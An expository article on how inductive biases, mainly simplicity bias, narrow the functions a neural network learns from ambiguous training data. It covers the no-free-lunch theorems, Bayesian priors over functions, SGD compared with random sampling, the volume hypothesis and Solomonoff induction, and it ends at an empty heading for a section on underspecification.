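# How inductive biases narrow what a model learns from ambiguous training data

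## Training data, consistent solutions and inductive bias

In machine learning, engineers collect examples of inputs with the right outputs instead of writing the rule a program should follow. A training procedure then adjusts the program until it reproduces those outputs. The program is often an artificial neural network, a mathematical function whose many adjustable numbers, called weights, together determine the output for each input. The network should also give good outputs on new inputs, but the examples alone don't determine those outputs, because many functions fit any finite set of examples and disagree on other inputs. The learner's inductive bias is whatever, other than the examples, determines which of these functions the network learns.

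Anyone who wants to predict how an AI system will behave in situations its training did not cover has to ask how far inductive biases narrow what the system could have learned. A similar question arose earlier in linguistics, where Noam Chomsky and others argued that children hear too little language to determine the grammar they acquire, so something in the child must make up the difference.

### A lamp with three switches

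Suppose a lamp depends on three switches, A, B and C, each off (0) or on (1). A rule for the lamp is a Boolean function, which takes binary inputs and returns one binary output. The switches have 2^3 = 8 settings, and a rule can assign on or off to each, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules. Someone tries five settings, written in the order ABC, and finds that the lamp is off at 000, 001 and 010 and on at 110 and 111.

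Those five observations eliminate 248 of the 256 rules. Three settings are still untried, and each could produce either output, so 2^3 = 8 rules remain. Each of these is a consistent solution, meaning a function that gives the right output on every training example, whatever it outputs for other inputs.

| The lamp is on when... | 011 | 100 | 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is on | off | on | on |
| A and B are on | off | off | off |
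| A is on, and B or C is on | off | off | on |
| A is on, and B is on or C is off | off | on | off |
| B is on, and A or C is on | on | off | off |
| A is on, or both B and C are on | on | on | on |
| at least two switches are on | on | off | on |
| C is on and B is on, or C is off and A is on | on | on | off |

The number of consistent solutions grows quickly. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) trained networks on 64 of the 128 settings of seven binary inputs, which leaves 2^64 consistent solutions, or about 2 × 10^19.

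### Why a learner needs a bias

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell gave the standard definition of bias in a 1980 Rutgers University technical report, *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*. He defined it as anything, other than agreement with the training examples, that leads a learner to choose one generalisation over another. In this sense, the term does not imply unfairness or error.

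The lamp example illustrates his argument that every learner needs a bias. A learner with no bias keeps all eight rules consistent with its five examples and treats them alike. Four of those rules light the lamp at 100 and four do not, and the split is the same at 011 and 101. The split is always even because every rule that lights the lamp at an untried setting has a counterpart that leaves it off there and agrees everywhere else. The unbiased learner can therefore repeat its five examples but has no basis for predicting the lamp at any untried setting. Further examples help only with the settings they cover.

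*The Relativity of Induction* (2020) lists several sources of inductive bias in a neural network: the architecture (how the parts of the network connect), the starting weights, the algorithm that adjusts them, when training stops, any penalty on particular weight settings, and the loss function that scores errors. An engineer can unintentionally shape the bias through any of these.

Mitchell's argument leaves open whether one bias might be best for every problem. The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others published in the 1990s, address that question. If each of the eight surviving rules is equally likely to be the true one, any guess for the three untried settings is right on all three under one rule, on two under three rules, on one under three rules, and on none under the remaining rule, so on average half the settings are right. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The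 no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, work through a similar case in which training covers six of eight inputs. The general theorem extends the result to every learning algorithm and every incomplete training set, provided the average weights all possible problems equally. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives a version in which the expected error with k possible labels is (k − 1)/k, so one half for two labels and nine tenths for ten.

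Engineers often choose among algorithms by cross-validation, in which they hold back some of the data and keep the algorithm that does best on it. Wolpert points out in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) that keeping the algorithm that does worst is just as good when performance is averaged evenly over all possible problems.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that weighing all problems equally amounts to assuming that nothing observed ever bears on anything unobserved, so it is unsurprising that no learner beats another under that assumption. Wolpert himself describes the even weighting as a tool for proofs, not a claim about the world. He takes the mathematics to show that performance depends on how well an algorithm is aligned with the problems it actually meets, and he argues that anyone who replies that real problems are not evenly distributed must also say how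 they are distributed. The disagreement is largely about which side has to justify its position. Whichever side is right, a weaker result still holds. For any learner that works from data alone, there is some problem on which it does badly and another learner does well, so although a learner needs a bias, no bias suits every problem.

### Priors and posteriors over functions

Let S be the training set and U(S) the set of all functions consistent with it. In the lamp example, U(S) has eight members. The prior P(f) is the probability that an untrained network with randomly drawn weights computes the function f. Many weight settings can compute the same function, and some functions have far more such settings than others, so the prior can be very uneven.

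Now imagine drawing weights at random over and over, and discarding every network that gets any training example wrong. Among the networks that remain, the share computing f is the posterior, P(f|S). Bayes' rule gives it as

P(f|S) = P(S|f) P(f) / P(S).

The term P(S|f) is 1 if f fits every example and 0 if it does not, which reduces the formula to

P(f|S) = P(f) / P(S) for f in U(S), and 0 otherwise.

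Here P(S) is the sum of the priors of all the functions in U(S), which is also the chance that an untrained network fits the training set. Dividing by P(S) scales the prior of every consistent function by the same factor, so a function that was ten times as probable as another beforehand is still ten times as probable afterwards.

The table below applies this to the lamp, using invented priors. The eight consistent rules have a combined prior of 0.20, and the 248 rules that the five examples contradict have the other 0.80.

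| The lamp is on when... | Prior | Posterior after five examples | Posterior after a sixth: off at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is on | 0.100 | 0.50 | 0 |
| A and B are on | 0.050 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| A is on, and B or C is on | 0.010 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| A is on, and B is on or C is off | 0.010 | 0.05 | 0 |
| B is on, and A or C is on | 0.010 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| A is on, or both B and C are on | 0.010 | 0.05 | 0 |
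| at least two switches are on | 0.006 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| C is on and B is on, or C is off and A is on | 0.004 | 0.02 | 0 |

After five examples, all eight rules are still possible, but two of them have three quarters of the probability. Narrowing is this reduction from all consistent solutions to those that a learner reaches with non-negligible probability. It also produces predictions where the unbiased learner had none. The rules that light the lamp at 100 have a total probability of 0.62, while those that light it at 011 have a total of only 0.15. The data are the same, so the whole difference comes from the prior.

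The last column shows the result if the lamp stays off in a sixth trial, at 100. This rules out the leading solution, although its prior was twice that of any other, and "A and B" becomes the most probable, at 0.66. A disambiguating test is an input, like 100, on which solutions that agree on the training data give different answers.

In practice, training starts from one random draw of weights and changes them in small steps that reduce the error, because repeatedly drawing weights at random and discarding the failures would take far too long. Experiments are needed to test whether networks trained this way arrive at each function about as often as P(f|S) predicts, since the theory alone cannot establish this.

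### Hard and soft constraints

The invented prior is a soft constraint because it makes some solutions less likely but excludes none. A hard constraint makes a solution impossible for the learner, which amounts to giving it a prior of zero. For example, a learner might be able to represent only rules about a single switch. After five examples it must choose "A is on", since no other single-switch rule fits. The sixth example rules out "A is on" too, so the learner has no rule left that fits the data. *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2000) makes the general point that if the set of functions available to a learner contains no good solution, no amount of data will produce one.

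Hard constraints do have an attraction, which is that they leave less for the data to rule out. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that soft ones can give the same benefit without the risk. His running example is fitting a curve of the form w_0 + w_1x + w_2x^2 + ... + w_Jx^J to a set of points. With a large J the curve can bend through every point, noise included, and one remedy is to cap J at a low number. Wilson keeps J large and has the fitting procedure minimise

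misfit to the data + Σ γ^j w_j^2, with γ greater than 1,

so that each higher power of x costs more than the one before. If the points lie on a straight line, many elaborate curves also pass through all of them, but the straight line carries the lowest penalty. If the points really do bend, the higher powers come in as needed. Wilson compared a penalised curve of order 15 with an unpenalised one and with a curve of order 2, on three problems of differing complexity, and the penalised curve did as well as or better than both at every size of training set.

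Convolutional networks for image recognition apply the same detector at every position in a picture. This hard constraint should ensure that shifting the picture only shifts the response. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have no such constraint. Yet Wilson cites a 2023 finding by Gruver and colleagues that, after training on images, transformers can satisfy this symmetry more closely than convolutional networks, because details of the convolutional networks' implementation break it.

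Linguists argue over the same distinction. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, a reply to commentators on their earlier article about language models, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) contrast a learner that only has to set a few categorical switches in a ready-made grammar with one under many soft constraints from various sources. The commentators Rawski and Heinz doubt that the contrast makes sense, because every learner faces at least the hard constraint that it can consider only hypotheses some computation can express. Futrell and Mahowald accept that this constraint exists but consider it trivial. They maintain that in large networks, the limits on what the network could represent matter less than the soft constraints within those limits. Focusing on the soft constraints seems right, at least for networks flexible enough to fit almost anything.

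### Simplicity as description length

The invented priors favoured rules that take few words to state. Researchers make "simple" precise by using description length. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program, in some fixed programming language, that outputs it. For a Boolean function, the object can be the full list of its outputs. A short program can print 64 zeros followed by 64 ones, but for a list of 128 coin tosses there is usually no shorter program than one that contains the whole list.

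No general method can compute this quantity, so experimenters use substitutes. Mingard and colleagues use a Lempel-Ziv-type measure, which is related to file-compression methods. The shortest length also depends on the programming language. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* explains that switching between two general-purpose languages changes it by at most a constant, however long the data. This constant hardly matters for long data but can matter a great deal for something as small as the lamp example. In a language with a one-word command for "at least two", that rule would be about as short as "A is on".

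Simplicity can also be measured by sensitivity instead of description length, as in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022). A function's sensitivity is the number of input bits that change the output when flipped alone, averaged over all possible inputs. Functions with low sensitivity also have short descriptions, but some functions with short descriptions have high sensitivity. For example, "the number of switches that are on is even" is short to state but has the highest possible sensitivity, because flipping any switch changes the answer.

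Description length also helps to explain why machine learning works despite the no-free-lunch theorems. These theorems average evenly over all problems, and almost all of those problems lack any pattern, since at most one random string of bits in 512 has a description ten or more bits shorter than itself. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, compressed the labels of various real data sets and found them far from random. A learner with a simplicity bias, a tendency to reach functions with short descriptions more often than those with long ones, can therefore do well on many of the problems people care about. The shortest consistent solution may still be wrong in a particular case.

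### Three questions about narrowing

Training involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. The seed is the number that fixes these choices, so a new seed gives a fresh run on the same data. Developers train many models in stages. Pretraining uses a large general corpus, and fine-tuning continues training the same model on a smaller, specific dataset. The pretrained weights bias what the model learns in fine-tuning. This is one case of a broader possibility that Baxter analysed, that a learner can acquire its bias from related tasks. An input is out of distribution if the training data contained nothing of its kind, such as a night photograph for a network trained on daylight scenes.

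An inductive bias can exclude a solution or only make it unlikely, and repeating the training does not settle which. A function with a posterior probability of one in a million will probably never turn up in a thousand runs, yet new examples could still make it the most probable function. They could never do this for a function that the learner cannot represent.

Strong constraints do not guarantee that runs with different seeds will agree with each other. A learner whose design rules out six of the eight lamp rules might still learn each of the other two in half its runs. With the invented posterior after five examples, two independent draws would match only about a third of the time. When Mingard and colleagues trained real networks from a thousand random starting points, the runs also converged on many different functions.

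Even if every run agrees, the runs may not have found what the designer wanted. If every run produced "A is on" while the lamp needs both A and B, every run would be wrong at 100 and at 101. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* raises this concern about simple solutions. It argues that, for problems that have resisted solution for decades, a very simple solution most likely relies on a superficial feature of the training data, and may pass a test on held-back examples from the same source but fail on somewhat different inputs.

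Researchers hold three main views on what narrows the range of solutions a model might learn from ambiguous data. Some think a built-in tendency towards simple functions accounts for most of the narrowing, because the data that networks learn from are themselves simple in the relevant sense. Others hold that training leaves important behaviour undetermined, so that models with equal scores on ordinary tests behave differently elsewhere. They call this underspecification. A third view, from the study of children's language, is that a learner with little evidence reaches the right solution only if specific prior constraints lead it there.

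## The view that a built-in preference for simple functions does the narrowing

The physicist Ard Louis and his Oxford collaborators, including Guillermo Valle-Pérez and Chris Mingard, make the fullest case for this view. They argue first that, before any training, the prior P(f) of a neural network gives simple functions far more probability than complex ones. Second, they argue that training reaches each consistent solution about as often as the posterior P(f|S) predicts, so the bias in the prior carries over to the trained network. If both claims are right, the architecture determines which solution the network is likely to learn, and the training algorithm is mainly a fast way to find weights that fit.

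Mingard and colleagues use this claim only to explain why networks with many more weights than training examples generalise at all. They don't try to explain why one reasonably good network does better than another, and they agree that details of training matter there. Evidence that the training method changes accuracy therefore refutes their claim only if the change is large enough.

### The prior of a random network

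Their main experiment uses functions of seven binary inputs, a larger version of the lamp with three switches. Seven inputs have 128 settings, so there are 2^128 possible functions, or about 3 × 10^38. The network has ten layers of 40 units each, which is enough to compute any of them. The researchers drew its weights at random 100 million times from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and recorded which function each draw computed. Some functions turned up many times, and these were the simple ones. If all functions were equally likely, the same one would almost certainly never turn up twice in that many draws.

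Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis had reported the same pattern in 2018. Writing K for the complexity of a function, measured by how well its list of 128 outputs compresses, they found

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK + b),

where a and b are constants that don't depend on the function. This is an upper limit. It prevents complex functions from being probable, but a particular simple function can still be improbable.

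Transformers show a related bias. Bhattamishra and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads its input one item at a time. They measured simplicity by sensitivity, or how often a function's output changes when one input bit flips. With random weights, transformers were more strongly biased towards low-sensitivity functions, and after training on Boolean functions they also learned less sensitive functions than the LSTMs did. When the right answer depended on only a few input bits and some training labels were wrong, the transformers still generalised almost perfectly, while the LSTMs fitted the errors and did badly on new inputs. These results are relevant to language models because they are transformers, although the tasks were far simpler than language.

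### How strong the bias has to be

A bias towards simple functions can be enormous and still be too weak, because there are so many more complex functions than simple ones. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each has a prior of about 2^−K, the two factors cancel:

P(K) ≈ 2^K × 2^−K = 1, up to a constant.

Here P(K) is the total probability of all functions with complexity K. A random network is then about as likely to compute a high-complexity function as a low-complexity one, even though any particular complex function is extremely unlikely.

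Suppose instead that the prior falls slightly more slowly, as 2^(−0.9K). A single function with K = 10 is then 2^90 (about 10^27) times as probable as a single function with K = 110. But there are 2^100 times as many functions at K = 110, so together they are 2^10 (about a thousand) times as probable as those at K = 10, and a learner with this prior will usually find a complicated function.

Mingard and colleagues could test this because their network used tanh units, which squash any number into the range from −1 to 1. Raising the standard deviation of the random weights, σ_w, moves such networks into a chaotic regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer and the simplicity bias weakens. With σ_w = 1, P(K) was nearly flat. With σ_w = 8, they estimated that the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but complex functions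 together accounted for most of the probability.

They then trained both versions on 64 of the 128 settings and tested them on the other 64. An unbiased learner, which picks evenly among the 2 × 10^19 consistent solutions, does no better than chance on the test half. On simple target functions, the network with σ_w = 1 did well and the network with σ_w = 8 did much worse. The difference shrank as the targets became more complex, and both networks did badly on very complex ones. This fits the no-free-lunch theorems, since a bias towards simple functions helps only when the right answer is simple.

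In a further experiment with 100 training examples, the researchers added a hard constraint to the soft one by discarding every solution above a chosen complexity limit. When the limit was below the target's complexity, learners usually could not fit the training set. Error was lowest when the limit exactly matched the target's complexity. Raising the limit further steadily increased the unbiased learner's error but barely affected the network with σ_w = 1. That network rarely reached the complex functions even when they were allowed, so its soft bias gave most of the benefit of a hard limit, as in Wilson's curve fitting.

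The same pattern appeared in image recognition. The group trained networks on 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and 5,000 small colour photographs from CIFAR-10. Error rose as σ_w increased and as they added layers, both of which weaken the simplicity bias in tanh networks. They could not calculate the full Bayesian prediction for systems of this size, so the image results agree with the theory but are a weaker test of it than the Boolean results.

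### Many solutions remain

The group trained the Boolean network from 1,000 random starting points for each of three targets. Even with σ_w = 1, where the bias is strong, the runs reached many different functions. The most common one was typically simpler than the target, so the bias can be too strong. With σ_w = 8, the runs typically ended at functions more complex than the target.

Many different functions have low error. A function that gets at most three of the 64 test inputs wrong is right on more than 95 per cent of them, and there are 43,745 such functions. Two runs could both score in that range and disagree on as many as six inputs. Narrowing 10^19 consistent solutions to tens of thousands would explain good average performance, but it would not let anyone predict what a particular network will do on a particular untried input. It also would not guarantee that the simple features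 a network learns are the ones its designer had in mind.

The theory does predict the spread of complexity among the trained networks. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs fits m randomly chosen examples with probability about (1 − ε)^m. With 64 examples, a function that is wrong on a tenth of inputs fits about one training set in 850, and one that is wrong on half of them fits about one in 10^19. Mingard and colleagues multiplied these probabilities by the prior P(K), which they had measured without training any networks. The result closely matched the complexities of the functions that trained networks learned, for both values of σ_w and several training set sizes.

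They also use a theorem that connects the prior directly to error. P(S) is the probability that a random network fits the training set, and the theorem gives approximately

P(S) ≲ e^(−mε), or equivalently ε ≲ −ln P(S) / m,

where ε is now the expected error on new inputs. Suppose that one random network in a million fits 64 examples. The bound then limits the error to about 22 per cent. For the unbiased learner, P(S) is 2^−64 and the bound is 69 per cent, which is useless for a yes-or-no question. A network generalises, on this account, because a random network of the same design would have had a fair chance of fitting the data by accident.

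### Training as approximate sampling

All of this concerns random networks, but engineers mostly train networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly takes a small random batch of examples and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error on that batch. SGD could easily favour some solutions that fit the training data over others for reasons unrelated to the prior.

*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) compares the probability that SGD, started from random weights, ends at a given function with the posterior probability of that function, P(f|S), which involves no training. If the two differed widely, SGD would be an important source of bias in its own right.

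They could not compare functions over every possible image, so they defined a function by the labels it gives to a fixed test set. All the tasks had two classes, so each function was a string of zeros and ones. To estimate the first probability, they trained between 10,000 and a million networks per experiment and counted how often each string appeared. For the second, they used a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that matches a random network exactly if the network is infinitely wide and approximately if it is wide but finite. They could draw samples from this distribution and count strings as before when they used one way of scoring errors. The other way required a further approximation, and they calculated the second probability only for functions that training had already found.

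The two probabilities agreed well across several architectures and across datasets of digits, pictures of clothing, film reviews and radar measurements. They also agreed when the group replaced plain SGD with popular variants such as Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. The posterior probability varied by hundreds of orders of magnitude among functions that fit the training data, and training usually reached the few functions with the highest posterior, which had low error and low complexity. Different optimisers gave slightly different distributions. Batch size also affected the distribution, but changing the learning rate (the size of each step) could cancel this effect.

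The agreement is impressive, but the Gaussian process describes infinitely wide networks. The comparison also mostly covers functions that turned up in training, so it provides less evidence about probable functions that training might have missed. The stopping point also matters, and in most of the experiments the group stopped training as soon as the network made no errors on the training set, whereas engineers often continue well beyond that.

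### Guess and check

The main objection is that, although random networks are biased towards simple functions, the optimiser is what makes trained networks generalise. Some theory supports this. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that when a straight boundary can separate two classes, gradient descent moves towards the boundary with the largest margin, which is the distance to the nearest examples. The training data don't require this, because a boundary that almost touched an example would fit them just as well.

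The most direct test follows the definition of the posterior by drawing random weights until a network fits the training data. Chiang and colleagues called this procedure guess and check, and argued in 2023 that the networks it finds generalise about as well as those SGD finds. They proposed the volume hypothesis, which holds that weight settings that generalise well take up most of the space of settings that fit the training data. If so, almost any method of fitting the data would find a network that generalises well.

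Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and found that the result depended on how the starting weights were chosen. They trained 2,000 small image networks with SGD to tell the digit 0 from the digit 7, using 16 examples, and collected 2,000 more by guess and check. When they drew the starting weights evenly between −1 and 1, as Chiang and colleagues had, SGD reached 83.6 per cent accuracy on new images and guess and check reached 82.8 per cent. With a standard choice of starting weights, SGD rose to 96.3 per cent and guess and check did not improve.

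This is because these networks used ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Multiplying all the weights in a layer by the same positive number changes the size of the outputs but not which class scores highest, so the scale of the weights cannot affect guess and check, though it does affect SGD. With large starting weights, a network already has a very low error score once it gets every training example right, so the steps become tiny and training nearly stops while the boundary is still close to some of the examples. Chiang and colleagues had in effect compared random networks with networks that SGD had barely finished training.

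Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by guess and check, which already fitted the training set perfectly. In almost all cases further training improved these networks, and they ended up resembling networks trained in the ordinary way. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that training just draws a typical solution. It also suggests that the agreement Mingard's group found in 2020 may be partly due to stopping at the first perfect fit, although the two studies' networks and data differed too much to be sure.

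Peleg and Hein's results also raise a question about the Boolean experiment, because they show that the scale of the starting weights can change what SGD does even when the prior stays the same. Mingard's group changed σ_w to change the prior, but σ_w also sets that scale. The best reply is that the prior, measured without training, predicted the complexity of the trained Boolean networks at both settings of σ_w. If slow or unfinished training had caused the difference between the settings, there would be no reason to expect that prediction to work.

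When Peleg and Hein widened their networks, SGD generalised better but guess and check did about as well as before, so they credit the improvement to SGD. When they added layers, guess and check got worse, and SGD got worse or stayed the same. They attribute this to the architecture, since deeper random networks were also less likely to fit the training data at all. Chiang and colleagues had reported that widening networks also helped guess and check, but they compared networks with similar error scores after adjusting for the size of the weights. Peleg and Hein show that a different and arguably better adjustment reverses that conclusion, so they rely mainly on plain test accuracy.

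The experiments stop at 32 training examples because guess and check is too slow beyond that. Random labels would match 32 yes-or-no examples about once in four billion tries. With 600 examples and ten classes, the chance is one in 10^600. Randomly guessed networks match the examples more often than random labels do, but still far too rarely for guessing to be practical.

### Measuring the volume without guessing

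Physicists face a similar problem when they count the arrangements of a material's atoms that have a certain energy, because the interesting arrangements are far too rare to find by chance. Some of their methods also work on neural networks. Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, applied one to a small network that learned to separate points on a spiral. Among weight settings with no training errors, those that took up the most volume had very high test accuracy, especially in deeper networks.

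Yang and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion for a wider range of tasks. According to *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026), most of the volume in many of those tasks had test scores at least as good as those of carefully tuned SGD, although in one case the effect disappeared once the network was wide enough. This seems to contradict Peleg and Hein. Pakman and colleagues noticed that the two sets of experiments used very different amounts of data, and measured what happens at amounts in between.

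They used networks in which every weight is either +1 or −1, so that volume becomes a matter of counting. For each combination of training accuracy A and test accuracy Q, they wanted the number of weight settings g(A, Q) that produce it. The Wang–Landau algorithm estimates this with a random walk:

1. It starts by assuming that every combination has the same count.
2. It flips a few weights at random and works out the new accuracies.
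3. It accepts the change with probability g(old)/g(new), or always if that ratio is above one. If the current estimate gives the new combination a thousand times as many settings as the old one, it accepts the move once in a thousand tries.
4. It multiplies the estimate for wherever it now is by a factor f, which makes later visits there less likely.
5. Once it has visited all combinations about equally often, it replaces f with its square root and continues, until f is almost exactly one.

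The walk is repeatedly pushed from common combinations into rare ones. If it visits all of them equally often, the estimates must have compensated correctly for how common each one is. The researchers then looked only at settings with perfect training accuracy and found the test accuracy with the highest count. The counts fall so steeply on either side of this peak that guess and check, if anyone could run it, would almost certainly find a setting with test accuracy close to it.

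They did this for three small image networks on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. The longest run took 645 hours. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly, first for random sampling and then for gradient descent on the full training set.

| Data and network | 30 examples | 300 examples | 600 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5 / 58.7 | 66.6 / 83.2 | 75.0 / 88.5 |
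| MNIST, deeper | 29.5 / 55.2 | 70.5 / 78.8 | 72.9 / 85.5 |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9 / 59.5 | 68.7 / 84.1 | 77.1 / 89.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7 / 58.8 | 62.1 / 76.5 | 67.3 / 76.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4 / 53.6 | 61.5 / 72.8 | 65.6 / 71.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4 / 61.2 | 62.0 / 77.5 | 68.1 / 79.6 |

For the base network on MNIST, the advantage of gradient descent falls from 30.2 percentage points with 30 examples to 13.5 with 600. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture dominates as the data increase. If so, Peleg and Hein used few enough examples for the optimiser to dominate, while Yang and colleagues used enough that it no longer did.

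Every gap is smaller at 600 examples than at 30, but some widen between 300 and 600. For the deeper network on MNIST, the gap grows from 8.3 points to 12.6 over that range. Pakman and colleagues also trained every network with SGD on small batches. In those runs, the gap widens slightly over the same range for the deeper network on MNIST and for the base and deeper networks on Fashion-MNIST. Accuracy varied by several points between training runs, so these increases may be noise.

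A bigger difficulty is that the gap in percentage points has to shrink as both methods approach 100 per cent accuracy. In the base network on MNIST, random sampling makes 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 examples, and 2.2 times as many with 600. This ratio also rises for the other two MNIST networks, but it falls for all three on Fashion-MNIST. Random sampling improves a great deal with more data, which supports the simplicity view. Whether it is catching up with gradient descent depends on the measure used, and at 600 examples it is still behind in every case.

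It is also uncertain how far the results apply to ordinary networks, whose weights vary continuously. The largest network in the study has about 152,000 weights, and the authors say they are not trying to model modern large-scale training.

Even where typical solutions are good, training may not reach them. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compares networks trained on modular arithmetic, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. Some came from a sampling method that favours weight settings with a large volume, and others from AdamW, a widely used variant of Adam. Both kinds had generalised to the original task. When the researchers then made them memorise new, noisy data, the sampled networks kept about 95 per cent accuracy on the original task, while the AdamW networks fell to about 75 per cent. If training sampled fairly from the solutions that fit the training data, this difference should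 not have appeared. The result complicates the usual form of the objection, which credits the optimiser with good generalisation, because here the optimiser seems to have made things worse.

### Why typical solutions can generalise

There is now a mathematical explanation of why random solutions might generalise. If a small network computes the right function, a much larger network can compute it too, by using some of its units to copy the small network and leaving the rest unused. The weights feeding into the unused units can then take any value without changing the output. Each small solution therefore corresponds to a huge number of settings of the large network, and smaller solutions leave more weights free. Far fewer settings produce a complicated function that needs every unit.

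Buzaglo and colleagues proved this in 2024 for networks whose weights come from a finite list of values. The proof doesn't directly extend to continuous weights, because ignoring a unit means setting some weights to exactly zero, and the probability of drawing that value is zero. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) gets around this by letting every weight vary slightly around its required value and showing that the output stays close enough to the right one.

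Their theorem concerns a network of width W and depth D, with weights drawn evenly from those that fit n training examples. If a smaller network of width w and depth d can explain the data, the probability of a wrong answer on a new input is, apart from constants and logarithms, at most about

w × d × W × D / n.

The bound applies to the smallest network that works, so we don't need to know that network's size. If W = 1,000, D = 10, w = 10 and d = 3, the large network has about ten million weights, but the formula gives 300,000/n, so the number of examples needed is in the hundreds of thousands instead of many millions. The theorem still gives no guarantee for a network this size trained on a few hundred examples. It is consistent with Peleg and Hein's results because they used far too little data for it to apply.

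Madhow and Wang also allow for wrong labels, which the network has to fit along with the right ones. If a fraction ε of the labels is wrong, the bound becomes roughly W × ε once there is enough data. When the width W is 1,000, the bound is informative only if fewer than one label in a thousand is wrong. Random networks may well tolerate more wrong labels than that, but the proof doesn't show that they do.

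Pakman and colleagues argue that the volume hypothesis, which these results could be read as supporting, follows from the simplicity view rather than competing with it. Whether a solution generalises depends on what the right answer is, so good solutions cannot fill most of an architecture's space for every task. But if simple functions take up more of the space, good solutions will fill most of it whenever the right answer is simple.

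### A preference for short programs

Even if networks do favour simple functions, that leaves open why this preference works. Arguing that simple functions have usually been right in the past assumes that the future will be like the past, which is the kind of assumption that needed explaining. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) makes this precise with a second version of the no-free-lunch argument. Even after someone has seen the solutions to many earlier problems, the solution to the next is a new data point, and without a prior bias the earlier solutions carry no information about it. The argument also applies to evolution, because natural selection can only favour creatures that guess well on new problems if some of the original population already did.

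They give an example with the numbers from 0 to 18, where arithmetic wraps around at 19. A function is observed to leave 4, 8 and 11 unchanged. The most obvious function that fits leaves every number unchanged, so it keeps 0 at 0. The function x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) also fits all three observations, but it turns 0 into 9. Each belongs to a family of 361 similar functions, so family size gives no reason to prefer the first. Both fit the data equally well, so only a bias can favor one over the other.

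Their answer is a bias towards short programs, in the form of Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It considers every possible computer program as a predictor and gives each one a weight that halves with every extra bit of length. Its prediction is the weighted average of all of theirs. Let w be the weight of some program and ν(x) the probability that this program gives to the data x. The average ξ(x) includes this program's share, so it cannot be smaller than w × ν(x). Taking logarithms,

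log 1/ξ(x) ≤ log 1/ν(x) + log 1/w.

The quantity log 1/ξ(x) is the total penalty for giving the data a low probability. A 100-bit program has a weight w of about 2^−100, so the average's total penalty is at most about 100 bits more than that program's, whether the data contain a thousand bits or a billion. A similar bound holds for every program, including the one that predicts best.

The weakness of any description length is that it depends on the choice of programming language, and someone could invent one in which the second function has the shorter description. Ebtekar and colleagues reply that length should be measured relative to everything the learner can already look up, such as software, documents and earlier data, which they call its information vantage point. They prove that another predictor can beat Solomonoff induction from that vantage point only to the extent that its program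 contains information, unavailable to the learner, about the data. No algorithm can create such information, so on this measure no realistic predictor is substantially better.

This is a strong result about total penalties, but a weaker guide to what a system will do in a specific new situation. A shortfall of 100 bits is negligible when spread over a billion predictions, but the theorem allows all 100 bits to fall on the few unusual inputs that someone cares about most. The result also guarantees only that nothing accessible does much better, so the predictions could still be wrong, as Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge.

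Solomonoff induction is impossible to compute, so the argument applies to real AI systems only if they approximate it. The evidence that they do is indirect. Ebtekar and colleagues cite the Oxford group's work on simplicity bias and the proof by Buzaglo and colleagues, and point out that small networks can encode small logic circuits. A circuit is not a general program, because it has a fixed number of steps and no memory to write to. Transformers come closer to general programs when they write out intermediate steps and read them back, as current language models do when they reason. Ebtekar and colleagues leave open whether the bias towards small networks extends to a bias towards all short programs, and what that would mean for networks trained in practice. They also cite Pakman and colleagues as evidence that random search generalises well, which is a generous reading because random search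 loses every comparison in the table of results.

Ebtekar and colleagues also discuss trained language models, which can pick up a new task from examples in their input without any change to their weights. Several researchers have argued that this resembles Bayesian inference or even Solomonoff induction. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on the output of randomly generated programs to teach them to predict as Solomonoff induction does. Ebtekar and colleagues note that this training data, like any other, does not determine how the networks behave on unseen inputs, so when the networks generalise well, it must be partly because of a bias they had before training. They recommend measuring how close that bias comes to a universal one.

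For large models, the simplicity view is mostly an extrapolation. The Boolean network has roughly 15,000 weights, and the random-sampling experiments used modest-sized networks on small sets of images. Mingard and colleagues expect SGD to help networks learn useful features of the data in ways researchers do not yet understand well. They also think that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the optimiser adds to the simplicity bias of a random network. Fine-tuning also starts from pretrained weights, so the prior that matters at that stage is no longer the P(f) of a random network, which is the only prior these experiments measured.

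## The view that training leaves important behaviour undetermined

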